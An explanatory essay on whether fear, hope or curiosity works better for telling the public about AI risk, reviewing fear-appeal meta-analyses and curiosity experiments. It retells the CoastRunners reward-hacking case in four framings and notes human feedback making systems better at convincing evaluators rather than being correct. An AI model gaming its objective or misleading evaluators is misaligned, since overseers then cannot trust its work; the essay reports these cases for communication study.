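# Fear and Curiosity in Telling the Public About AI Risk

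## What fear appeals and curiosity appeals are, and what they can be for

Fear appeals and curiosity appeals are two ways to get the public to take notice of a risk. In a fear appeal, the speaker describes a harm and urges people to prevent it. In a curiosity appeal, the speaker poses a question or puzzle to make people want to know the answer. Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals for about seventy years. Scientists who spoke to the public about nuclear weapons and climate change had to choose between the two approaches, and people who explain AI risks now face the same choice.

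"AI risk" covers several dangers that have little in common except the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-initiated review by more than 100 experts, sorts them into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions, and effects on society at large, such as lost jobs. Misuse and crime already do substantial damage, and the number of incidents is rising fast, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Other dangers are hypothetical, such as loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or never. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find that implausible. A risk of extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is called an existential risk. The alignment problem, the technical problem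 of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, underlies the worry about control. Researchers define alignment in several ways, some of them conflicting, but much current work aims simply to get AI to behave as intended, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains. This is hard partly because developers train a system on a score that they can compute, and the score often captures only part of what they want.

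### The terms

Framing means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress, which shapes how the audience understands it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, argued that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. He illustrated the power of wording with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the programmes were described this way, 72 percent chose the certain option. The psychologists then described the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only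 22 percent chose the certain option with this wording.

A swing of 50 points is not typical. *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a research review by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, summarizes pooled results from many studies of health messages. The messages stressed either what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting, and they had weak effects or none on attitudes and intentions.

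A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm that will follow if they don't take the advice. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes its usual form as a conditional sentence: if you do not do this, something very bad will happen. The message therefore has two parts, the threat and the advice. The threat is the danger as the audience sees it, and it combines severity (how bad the harm would be) with susceptibility (how likely it is to reach them). People can rate one high and the other low. A listener may agree that human extinction would be as bad as anything could be and still put the chance near zero. The same listener may expect a call next week from a swindler using a cloned voice, which is a much smaller harm.

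The other part is efficacy, the belief that the advised action works (response efficacy) and that one can carry it out (self-efficacy). This is easier to establish for vaccination, where the action is getting an injection at a clinic, than for AI. *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, suggests telling people that they can write to their elected representatives. Nearly anyone can write a letter, so self-efficacy is not much of a problem. It is less certain that the letter will change what an AI company does, and a sceptical reader will notice this. Theories of how fear persuades mostly focus on the balance between threat and efficacy. Many warnings advise no action, and these count here as fear alone.

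A hope appeal is a message that persuades by describing a good outcome and how to reach it. Worthington's textbook chapter *Hope Appeals* ties the term to a specific action that the audience should take, as in a fear appeal. Nabi and Myrick (2019) proposed in *Uplifting Fear Appeals* that the efficacy part of a fear appeal probably goes with a different emotion from fear, and their subtitle names hope. If they are right, a good fear appeal already contains some hope. The two kinds of appeal differ in whether the message starts with a harm to avoid or something worth having.

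Curiosity is the wish to know something for its own sake, prompted by noticing that one does not know it. Psychologists use the term "information gap" for the difference between what a person knows and what they have come to want to know. Interest is a readiness to keep paying attention to a subject, and it does not depend on a particular missing fact. Someone can be interested in trains for thirty years, but their curiosity about why a train stopped in a field ends when the guard explains. This difference matters to anyone who wants an audience to come back, because a puzzle with a satisfying answer can end people's attention to a subject as well as attract it.

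In their full form, fear appeals and hope appeals include advice on what to do. A curiosity appeal can teach people something fascinating about AI, but the communicator has to add any advice separately.

### Theme and tone

People who argue about how to talk about AI often confuse a message's theme with its tone. The theme is the subject, such as jobs, children or extinction. The tone is how the message approaches the audience, such as with alarm, a puzzle or hope. Any theme can go with any tone. "A machine will have your job in five years" is an alarm about work. "Which half of your job would be hardest to hand to a machine, and why?" is a puzzle about work, and a proposal for sharing the gains from automation could be a hopeful message about work. Extinction can be a puzzle too, as in "How would you switch off a program that had copied itself elsewhere?"

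A communicator who stops talking about extinction and warns about jobs instead is still making a fear appeal. Losing a job is a less severe threat than extinction, but people can more easily imagine it happening to them. The Center for AI Safety's guide gives separate advice on theme and tone. On theme, it recommends listening for worries about unemployment, bias or misinformation and starting from those, since a worry that a system has learned the wrong thing from its data is already close to the alignment problem. On tone, it warns against scaremongering for its own sake, arguing that people without any source of hope end up hopeless. This is practical advice from campaigners, and the guide cites no experiment to support it.

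The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments. If researchers compare an alarming message about extinction with a puzzle about chatbots, and the puzzle does better, they cannot tell whether the audience preferred the puzzle format or the topic of chatbots.

### What a communicator may want

"Does it work?" has no answer until somebody says what the message was for. A person who explains AI risk may be after any of these:

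- attention: people stop, click, or keep watching. For a whole public the equivalent is salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important;
- understanding: they can explain afterwards what the problem is;
- perceived risk: they judge the harm to be worse or more likely than they did before;
- credibility: they believe the speaker, and go on believing when the next piece of news comes in;
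- support for a policy: they tell a pollster that they favour a law or a treaty;
- action: they write the letter, give the money, change their vote;
- recruits to research: a few of them go to work on the problem.

The National Academies committee drew up a comparable list of five goals for communicating science in general: sharing the findings and excitement of science, raising appreciation of it, informing a particular decision, influencing opinion and behaviour, and engaging with different groups so that their views count. It held that each goal needs its own approach. Engagement has no counterpart in the list above because it requires a conversation, which a warning or a puzzle does not provide. The committee described persuasion as a goal for cases where the weight of evidence clearly shows that some choices have consequences for public health or safety, and smoking was one of its examples.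 Evidence on AI-assisted fraud may meet that standard. Experts disagree about loss of control, so a campaigner has a weaker basis for persuading people about it than an anti-smoking campaign has.

A message can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another, most obviously because people drop out between noticing and acting. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles on frightening vaccination messages. In general, the messages led people to look for information and talk about vaccination, and improved their attitudes and intentions, but the effects were larger on attention and attitudes than on intentions. Only one study measured behaviour. In it, health communicators used a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the two groups took up the vaccine equally. That single study cannot show that fear never moves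 people to act. The review also cites a pooled correlation of 0.64 between attitudes and intentions, which means that attitudes account for about 41 percent of the variation in intentions, and people may still not act on what they intend.

Helping people understand an issue is no more reliable a way to win their support. The National Academies committee found that once researchers account for people's values and background, the link between knowledge of science and attitudes toward it is weakly positive, absent or even negative. Large majorities want labels on genetically modified food, though far fewer people know much about it. An explainer could therefore teach thousands of people what the alignment problem is without changing their views on regulation.

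Making a risk seem serious can conflict with staying credible. A speaker who leaves out the uncertainty sounds more alarming and more authoritative, but may lose the audience's trust if new findings force a revision. Admitting uncertainty leads some people to trust the speaker more, but others take it as a sign of poor science.

The outcomes also need different numbers of people. A law needs broad support, or at least broad tolerance, while a research field can grow by a few recruits at a time. If a lecture bores nearly everyone but sends three people out of a thousand into alignment research, it has failed as a campaign but done very well as recruitment. A survey that reports only the average change of opinion in the room won't show those three.

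### One boat race, told four ways

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI, describes a small failure in training an agent, a program that learns by trial and error to raise its score. The agent played a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough. Instead, the agent went round in a wide circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

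People have framed this event in different ways. Clark and Amodei called it "harmless and amusing" in the context of a video game and drew a general lesson about imperfect measures. Researchers at DeepMind (2020) used it to make the technical point that extra rewards can change an agent's best strategy. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists it as an unintentional safety failure that happened "post-deployment", though the agent was in an internal test.

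The following four messages are made up, but they keep the facts of the case. The first is fear alone.

> Researchers trained an AI to score points in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the course, it circled through the same three targets, crashing and on fire, and outscored human players by 20 percent. Companies also train far more powerful systems on imperfect scores, and one of those systems may one day set a power station on fire.

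All the fear is in the last sentence, which is a forecast and not a fact about the game. Take it away and the story is funny. The message might raise perceived risk, and it leaves the reader with nothing to do about it. Fear with an action repairs that:

> Researchers trained an AI to score points in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the course, it kept circling through the same three targets, with its boat crashing and on fire, and outscored human players by 20 percent. One day a similar failure may set a power station on fire. Ask your representative to support public funding for research to fix the problem before that happens.

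This message keeps the same threat but adds efficacy. A reader has to believe that the letter could bring the money and that the money could bring a fix. The second belief is less certain than the message suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it unclear whether existing lines of research on misalignment will be enough as systems grow more capable.

For curiosity, the same facts go in a different order.

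> An AI in a boat-racing game crashed, caught fire, did not finish the course, and still outscored human players by 20 percent. How did it score so high? It went in circles, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, because the researchers had trained it to score points. What should they have trained it to do instead?

The result now comes before the cause, so the reader waits a moment for the explanation. It contains no forecast or request. The closing question is a small example of the alignment problem. The obvious answer, to reward finishing, works better for a race than for most tasks because a race has a finish line. A reader who works this out has understood something that neither frightening version explains. Another reader will laugh, tell a friend about the burning boat, and be no more worried about AI than before.

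The hope version goes back to the request.

> Researchers trained an AI to score points in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the course, it circled through the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, and outscored human players by 20 percent. The researchers caught the mistake in a game, where it hurt nobody, and have remedies to try, such as having people judge the AI's performance. You can ask your representative to support public funding for that research, which could give us AI systems that do what we mean.

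The hopeful message makes the same request as the fear version, so an experiment comparing the two would mainly test tone. The puzzle differs from both in tone and makes no request, so comparing it with either would test both differences at once. The hopeful message leaves out how well its remedy has worked. Clark and Amodei proposed human feedback, among other methods, but warned that these methods might have shortcomings of their own. In a later experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing their evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

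## Fear appeals tested, from dental hygiene lectures to 248 samples

In the best-known early experiment on fear appeals, in 1953, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave mild and frightening lectures on dental hygiene. According to Simpson (2017), in *Appeal to fear in health care*, the mild version changed attitudes more and was better at keeping them from slipping back. Janis and Feshbach thought that frightened people defend themselves against a message. Some stop paying attention to the subject, and some turn on the speaker and reject the argument. Others later forget the message, lose interest or decide that the threat was never that serious.

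During the 1960s, other psychologists found that more frightening messages tended to persuade people better, whereas the earlier research had suggested that communicators should go easy on fear. Summing up the decade, Simpson writes that strong fear left people with firmer intentions to act than mild fear did, but that they then behaved much as before.

A 1965 study of tetanus vaccination suggested what was missing. Howard Leventhal and colleagues urged people to get the injection, and gave some of them a map and a time to go. Those people were more likely to go than the rest. The map removed a small practical obstacle for people who wanted the injection, without making tetanus more frightening or the vaccine more effective, so it belongs under self-efficacy.

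### The extended parallel process model

Leventhal went on to argue that a frightened person has two problems, the danger and the fear. They can reduce the danger by having the injection, or reduce the fear, at least temporarily, by throwing the leaflet away. He called his account the parallel process model because people work on both problems at the same time. It was vague about when one response would dominate.

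Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, describes the judgments people make before they act. They judge the threat by its severity and their susceptibility to it, and they judge their chances of coping with it by the two kinds of efficacy. The emotion of fear plays only a small part in the theory.

In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte combined Leventhal's and Rogers's theories into the extended parallel process model, which became the standard theory of fear appeals. She took the distinction between controlling the danger and controlling the fear from Leventhal, and the judgments about threat and efficacy from Rogers. In her model, those judgments determine whether a person tries to control the danger or the fear. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* recounts that she also made fear itself central again.

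In the model, people respond in steps. A gardener, for example, might read in a leaflet that tetanus can enter through a scratch and can kill.

1. She appraises the threat. If she thinks that tetanus is mild, or that she will never catch it, she stops there. She isn't frightened, and the leaflet goes in the bin.
2. If the threat seems real, she becomes frightened, and the fear pushes her to appraise efficacy. Does the vaccine work? Can she get to a clinic?
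3. If both answers are yes, she moves to danger control and makes an appointment.
4. If either answer is no, she is still frightened and has no way to reduce the danger. All she can reduce is the fear. She might avoid the subject, or tell herself that health leaflets always exaggerate. This is fear control, and *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoidance, minimization and rejection of the message among its forms.

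In Witte's account, more fear strengthens whichever response the gardener's sense of efficacy has already led her to. The same leaflet could lead one reader to visit the clinic and another to avoid the subject for good, and an experimenter who averaged their responses might see no effect. This could explain why mild fear worked better in the dental lectures and strong fear worked better in many later experiments, though it is an explanation after the fact.

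Witte and Mike Allen tested the idea in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which pooled earlier experiments. Strong fear combined with a high-efficacy message seemed to change behaviour the most. They advised practitioners to use fear cautiously, because it might backfire on people who did not believe they could avert the threat.

### The average effect, and what changes it

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was the largest on fear appeals when it came out. It included experiments in which one group received a more frightening message than another and researchers then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The 127 articles that qualified covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. For each sample, the meta-analysis compared the most frightening message with the least frightening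 alternative, which could be no message, a neutral one or a milder fear appeal.

They expressed each result as d, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average.) The more frightening message usually did better, with an average d of 0.29. The true average plausibly lies between 0.22 and 0.35, the 95 percent confidence interval.

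If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61 percent of people who saw the stronger appeal score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 percent if the appeal had no effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the stronger appeal would score higher about 58 times in 100. That shift would be useful to a campaigner who reaches millions, but it is too small to notice in a single listener.

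Effects varied across the samples far more than chance would explain, so Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for features of the message and the advice that were associated with larger or smaller effects.

| Kind of message or comparison | Average d | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| No efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
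| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
| Advises a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Advises a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

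Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of messages without one. That fits Witte's model. But the messages without one still had a positive effect on average, which is evidence against the claim that fear without a remedy generally backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals reliably did harm.

Adding one sentence to a message can raise susceptibility without changing severity. In a Dutch-led experiment on breast self-examination, one message said that one in fourteen women would develop breast cancer. Another gave the same figure and added that the reader ran that risk too. When Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at behaviour separately, the interval for messages that stressed only severity ran from −0.08 to 0.42, so the true effect might be zero. For messages that stressed both, it ran from 0.24 to 0.63. Telling people only how terrible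 something is seems less effective at getting them to act than also telling them that it could happen to them.

Fear appeals worked better when they recommended one-time actions than repeated ones, as expected, since getting an injection takes less effort than exercising for life. But the number of repetitions may not be the cause, because nobody assigned topics to these experiments at random, and vaccination differs from exercise in many other ways. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their comparisons between studies, and it also applies to the efficacy result.

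The comparison of high with moderate fear bears most directly on Janis and Feshbach. One researcher's "moderate" message may be as frightening as another's "strong" one, so Tannenbaum and colleagues used only experiments with at least three levels of fear. On average, the strongest level did no better or worse than the middle one, so extra fear past a moderate level appears to gain nothing. The tetanus study appears twice in this comparison. One of its entries, a d of −2.58 among 59 people who had previously had the vaccine, is very odd because the effect is several times larger than almost any other in the set. Leaving it out moves a plain average of the samples only from about −0.06 to about 0.06, so the result hardly depends on it.

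These experiments compare different people who saw different messages. But Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, point to newer research that follows fear within the same person, where its relation to persuasion is curved. Averages across groups can hide such a curve, so Janis and Feshbach may have been partly right about individuals.

### Fear itself, and the mention of death

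Only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 meta-analysis include a measure of fear. In those, people who saw the stronger appeal reported more fear, by a full standard deviation. In the other 177, researchers assumed that the appeal caused fear. A picture of a diseased lung can also disgust people or make them angry at tobacco companies, and either emotion might help persuade them. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore claim an effect for frightening messages, not for fear itself.

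They also tested terror management theory, which holds that people reminded that they will die first push the thought away and later protect themselves from it by building up their self-esteem. The theory predicts that mentioning death will help a health message that recommends dieting, because a better figure raises self-esteem. Mentioning death should hurt a message against tanning, because people tan to look good and will cling to whatever makes them feel good about themselves. The reminder should also work better after a delay, once people have finished pushing the thought away.

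Eighty-nine of the samples involved messages that mentioned death explicitly, and the results didn't clearly support the theorists' predictions. When the advice was to give up something that bolsters self-esteem, the effect averaged −0.11 for messages that mentioned death and 0.48 for messages that didn't. The theorists expected a difference in this direction, but the 0.48 comes from six samples and the intervals overlap. Messages that mentioned death had a larger average effect after more than two weeks (0.35) than on the same day (0.16), which the theorists also expected. But messages that never mentioned death also had a somewhat larger effect after more than two weeks (0.46) than on the same day (0.34).

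These tests were weak. Some articles printed only part of the message, so the coders may have missed the word "death" in a few, which would make any real difference harder to detect. Writing about human extinction almost always involves death, and the theory gives writers no firm reason to be worried or reassured by that.

### Six studies against 248 samples

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had already done a meta-analysis with much stricter criteria. They required a measure of behaviour and a design that crossed threat with efficacy, giving each of four groups a different combination of high or low threat and high or low efficacy. Only a design like this can show directly whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy. Six studies met both criteria.

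In those six, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). This is close to what Witte's model predicts. Peters and colleagues concluded that nobody should use a threatening message unless a pilot study has shown that the intervention raises efficacy.

An experiment by Smalec and Klingle (2000), one of the 248 samples, illustrates the pattern. They tried to persuade people with bulimia to seek help. One version of the message reassured readers that this would be easy, since they only had to talk to someone who was there to help. Another said that it would probably be hard to admit the problem to a stranger. The fear appeal had a d of 1.40 with the reassurance and −0.60 with the discouragement. Each figure comes from 22 people, so the exact sizes are unreliable, but the gap is very large. Other experiments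 don't fit this pattern. When Wurtele and Maddux (1987) used fear to promote exercise, the message worked best with no efficacy statement (d = 1.42), less well with a statement that exercise prevents heart attacks (0.75), and not at all with a statement that exercising is easy (−0.11).

The disagreement became an open dispute in 2018. Gerjo Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) and concluded that it did not support positive effects of fear appeals. They complained that health psychologists kept promoting them anyway. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, John Malouff summarised their case. They argued that no convincing experiment shows that fear changes health behaviour in the absence of high self-efficacy, and that smokers, the target of many frightening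 campaigns, have little confidence that they can quit. Malouff agreed with part of this. White and Albarracín replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* counts at least seven published comments in all. Public bodies also disagree. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks them ineffective.

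The two camps are small. Dolores Albarracín co-wrote the 2015 meta-analysis, the 2018 reply and the 2022 meta-analysis. Peters, Ruiter and Kok wrote the 2013 meta-analysis and, with others, the 2018 critique. The camps have mostly read the same literature, but they disagree about which studies to include and what counts as success.

Defining success is simpler. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single score for each sample. They argued that the three tend to go together, but only 17 of the 248 samples measured all three. A sample in which people only came to think worse of smoking counts towards the average just as one in which they stopped would. Simpson reasonably objects to this, but he is wrong that Tannenbaum and colleagues failed to report behaviour separately. They did so in an appendix, and found results consistent with the combined score.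 Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour. Health campaigners ultimately care about behaviour, but few experimenters measure it, so this choice leaves only six studies, and a single unusual result can matter a lot.

Study selection explains more of the disagreement about efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues coded whether a message contained an efficacy statement. A message about brushing one's teeth may well lack one because nobody doubts that they can brush, so its readers have high efficacy anyway. In the experiments that Peters and colleagues selected, the researchers set out to make efficacy high for some people and low for others. A message without an efficacy statement therefore doesn't imply low efficacy, and fear can easily work in the first condition and fail in the second. Some of the 0.21 for messages without a statement probably comes from people who already knew what to do.

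The camps nearly agree on how much efficacy information helps when a message is already frightening. Bigsby and Albarracín analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, leaving out attitudes, and found an average effect of 0.31 for fear appeals. In 19 comparisons where everyone had received a strong fear appeal and only the efficacy information differed, adding that information improved intentions and behaviour by 0.79. Peters and colleagues had found an effect of 0.71 for efficacy under high threat, from a much smaller set of studies. Both figures are more than twice the effect of fear. For a speaker who already has a frightening message, improving the advice looks like a better use of time than making the message more frightening.

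Bigsby and Albarracín also separated the two kinds of efficacy, which earlier meta-analysts had mostly combined. The average effect was 0.35 when messages said that the advised action works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). This goes against Witte and Rogers, who thought that people need both. It also seems to conflict with the tetanus map, though perhaps making an action easier helps more than saying it is easy. But only one of the 84 papers, the exercise study by Wurtele and Maddux, varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy, so hardly anyone has tested self-efficacy statements by themselves.

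None of these meta-analyses compares fear with another kind of appeal. The comparison groups got a less frightening message or none at all, so the average effect of 0.29 shows only that fear can work better than those. Simpson also notes that an experiment comparing a frightening lecture with a slightly less frightening one can't tell a campaigner whether to frighten people or build up their confidence. Nor can it show whether fear works better than a puzzle or a hopeful message.

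### Outside the laboratory

The participants are another reason for caution. Their average age in the 2015 meta-analysis was about 23, and two thirds were women, for whom fear appeals seem to work slightly better. University students made up 145 of the samples and had an average d of 0.34. The 45 samples from the general population averaged 0.14, with an interval that starts at zero. These intervals also overlap, so Tannenbaum and colleagues did not count the difference as real, but the lower figure is still relevant to anyone planning to address the general public. In most samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the fear appeal, and people may feel differently a month later.

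Campaigns against drunk driving give some idea of how fear appeals affect behavior on the road. The Australian state of Victoria began showing graphic television advertisements in 1989, and by 1992 road deaths had fallen by nearly half. But the state was also using speed cameras and compulsory breath tests, and the advertisements publicized the enforcement, so drivers may have feared the police more than a crash. Simpson reports that during a similar campaign in New Zealand, fatal crashes fell among women aged 15 to 34 and men aged 35 to 54, but not among young men, the campaign's main target.

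An audience that has already heard the warning is another difficult case. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* describes an experiment run during the pandemic, in which researchers gave people articles that differed in threat and efficacy. The more threatening article raised perceived threat only from 16.53 to 16.86 on their scale, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and intentions to follow the rules did not change. Because the article added so little perceived threat, the result is weak evidence about the effects of strong fear. It may be better evidence of how hard it is to alarm people further about something that has been in the news every day.

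### Dangers that one person cannot avert

Almost all of this research concerns dangers that people can do something about by themselves. Four fifths of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons are about health. A gardener who fears tetanus can get an injection that protects her whatever her neighbours do. Individuals have no comparable protection against nuclear war or an AI system that has escaped human control. A citizen can write to a representative, but the letter helps only if many others write, the government acts, and its action works.

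That makes response efficacy the weak point, and it is the part of a message with the best evidence behind it. People would not believe a claim that the letter will prevent the disaster, and the claim would probably be false. A narrower claim is easier to defend, for instance that representatives count letters on a bill, or that an earlier treaty followed public pressure. Experiments on vaccines and condoms cannot settle whether such a modest claim gives people a strong enough sense of efficacy.

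Fear control may also have fewer personal consequences when the danger is collective. A smoker who persuades himself that the warnings are exaggerated keeps smoking and risking his health. Someone who persuades herself that AI is harmless gains some peace of mind and faces about the same risk from AI as before, since her opinion changes almost nothing. If Witte is right about how people handle fear, communicators should expect more denial about AI risk than in a vaccination campaign. No study in these meta-analyses tests that, so it remains an inference from the theory.

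Other findings seem more likely to apply to AI risk. A message about extinction has little to gain from more severity, but it usually lacks a reason to think the harm could reach the reader within a period they care about. Making an already frightening message more frightening probably won't help. It is sensible to ask for one definite act, such as signing a petition, before asking for a lifetime of activism, although the evidence that fear appeals work better for one-time actions comes from studies in which the act protected the person who did it.

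The dispute over behaviour can matter less when the goal is political. A doctor's message fails if the patient adopts the right attitude but never comes in for the injection. A campaigner for a law may need little more from most people than the right attitude, expressed to a pollster or in a voting booth. The combined score that critics dislike in the 2015 meta-analysis is closer to what the campaigner wants than a strict count of behaviour would be. It would still be the wrong measure for someone trying to get people to give money or change careers.

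The meta-analyses include a few messages about the environment or society, which are the closest they come to covering collective dangers. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who counted attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour, found an average d of 0.24 for these messages in 13 samples. Bigsby and Albarracín left out attitudes and found 0.06 in 11 comparisons. Fear may therefore change people's opinions about shared dangers more than it changes what they plan to do about them. But the two teams chose their studies differently, so the gap could have other causes, and later experiments on climate and AI messages are better evidence.

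## Curiosity tested in laboratories and in headlines

Researchers who study fear appeals mostly measure whether a message changed what people think or do about a danger. Researchers who study curiosity have measured other things, such as how much people will give up for an answer and whether they still remember it two weeks later. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with the average effect of 0.29 for fear appeals, but they do show fairly precisely when a question makes someone curious.

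### The information gap

As Marvin and Shohamy (2016) recount, the psychologist William James described curiosity in 1890 in terms of a gap or inconsistency in what one knows, and Daniel Berlyne traced it in 1960 to the discomfort of uncertainty. Much of the later work starts from the economist George Loewenstein, who in *The psychology of curiosity* (1994) called curiosity a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice something missing from their knowledge or understanding.

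A new fact can change both what people know and what they want to know. Suppose a woman knows nothing about the house across the road and has no questions about it. Then a neighbour mentions that the owner pays a gardener every month, and that nobody has seen him for six years. She now knows slightly more but wants to know much more, so the gap between what she knows and what she wants to know has grown. Later she hears that he works on a research ship, then which ship, then why he keeps the house. Each answer narrows the gap, and by the time only trivial details are left, she has stopped asking.

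So total ignorance and near-certainty both keep curiosity low. At first she couldn't see that anything was missing, and by the end she had little left to learn. Anyone who wants to make an audience curious has to tell them something first, which is why the boat-race puzzle starts with the result.

### Forty trivia questions

Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested the theory on 19 students at the California Institute of Technology in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009). The students lay in a brain scanner and read 40 trivia questions, such as which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing (the violin). For each question, they guessed silently, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7, and rated their confidence in the guess. Then they saw the answer.

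If P is a student's confidence as a fraction, then P(1 − P) measures how uncertain she is that her guess is right. It is zero when P is 0 or 1 and largest when P is 0.5. The curve that best fitted the ratings was

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P),

with curiosity in standard deviations from the student's own average. At 50 percent confidence, the curve gives a curiosity about half a standard deviation above average. At zero confidence it is about half a standard deviation below, and at full confidence nearly 0.9 below. For three quarters of the students, curiosity peaked between 45 and 55 percent.

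The formula includes a student's uncertainty about her guess but leaves out her uncertainty about the answer. Students who were sure their guesses were wrong were not the most curious, even though they were still very unsure of the answer. This fits Loewenstein's claim about ignorance.

When a question made the students more curious, the scans showed more activity in the caudate, a part of the brain that is active when people expect a reward. Kang and colleagues acknowledged that the students might just have been more attentive, so they tested whether people would give up tokens or time for the answers. Ten students got 25 tokens to spend on the answers to 50 questions. Another 20 had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for each answer, but could skip ahead without seeing it. In both groups, people spent tokens or waited more often when they were more curious. A rise of one standard deviation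 in curiosity went with an extra 3.7 seconds of waiting.

The best-known result is about memory. Sixteen other students answered the same questions, and the researchers then unexpectedly asked them to come back 11 to 16 days later. Twelve did. Among the questions they had first guessed wrong, they remembered more answers to the ones that had made them most curious than to the ones that had made them least curious, with a d of 1.11. That is a large effect, but it comes from only twelve people. Kang and colleagues also did not control which questions made each student curious, so the questions that interested students more may also have had answers that were easier to remember. Other psychologists have since found that curiosity improves learning only slightly.

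### Showing people what they don't know

In these trivia experiments the knowledge gap already existed, but a communicator needs to know whether pointing out a gap makes people want to close it. Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, tested this in two online experiments with 501 and 511 people. The subject was elephant conservation in Botswana, which few of them probably had strong feelings about. Everyone took a quiz with three questions on each of six chapters, then chose whether to read or skip each chapter. Before choosing, half of them saw a bar showing how much they knew about the chapter, from 0 to 100 percent, while the rest saw only its topic.

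People who saw a bar showing that they knew one or two thirds of the material were more likely to read the chapter than people with similar scores who saw no bar. In the second experiment, where everyone knew another quiz was coming, they also improved more. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who read everything or skipped everything, which they expected to be about half the sample, but the main findings of the first experiment held with those people included.

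Each quiz question had four possible answers, so a person guessing at random had a 58 percent chance of getting at least one of three right. Many people whose bar showed that they knew a third of a chapter may have known nothing about it, and the bar could still have made them curious. If so, how much people think they know matters more than how much they know. Frede and colleagues also describe ten experiments in which Metcalfe and colleagues told people whether their answers to general knowledge questions were right. People who were confident but wrong became more curious about the correct answer, while those who learned that they were right stopped being curious. This suggests asking an audience to guess before explaining anything, ideally on a question that most people will get wrong with some confidence.

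Curiosity doesn't always peak at middling confidence, though. Frede and colleagues also review a theory by Dubey and Griffiths, in which people are most curious about information they expect to both learn from and use. If the things people feel surest about are also the likeliest to come up again, they are most curious about what they half know, because they still have something to learn about it and a fair chance of using it. If everything is equally likely to come up, they are most curious about what they know least. By that reasoning, a clerk who knows nothing about AI but expects to work with it next year might be curious about it.

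Repeating a question does not seem to make people more curious about the answer. *Does repetition enhance curiosity to learn trivia question answers* describes two experiments in which people saw 60 trivia questions, half of them twice, and got the answers to the repeated ones only on the second showing. Their curiosity about a question was the same both times. When new and repeated questions were mixed, people were more curious about the new ones. A campaigner can repeat the same warning for months to keep it in people's minds, but one who relies on puzzles probably needs to keep finding new ones.

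### Interest, and the sense that one can understand

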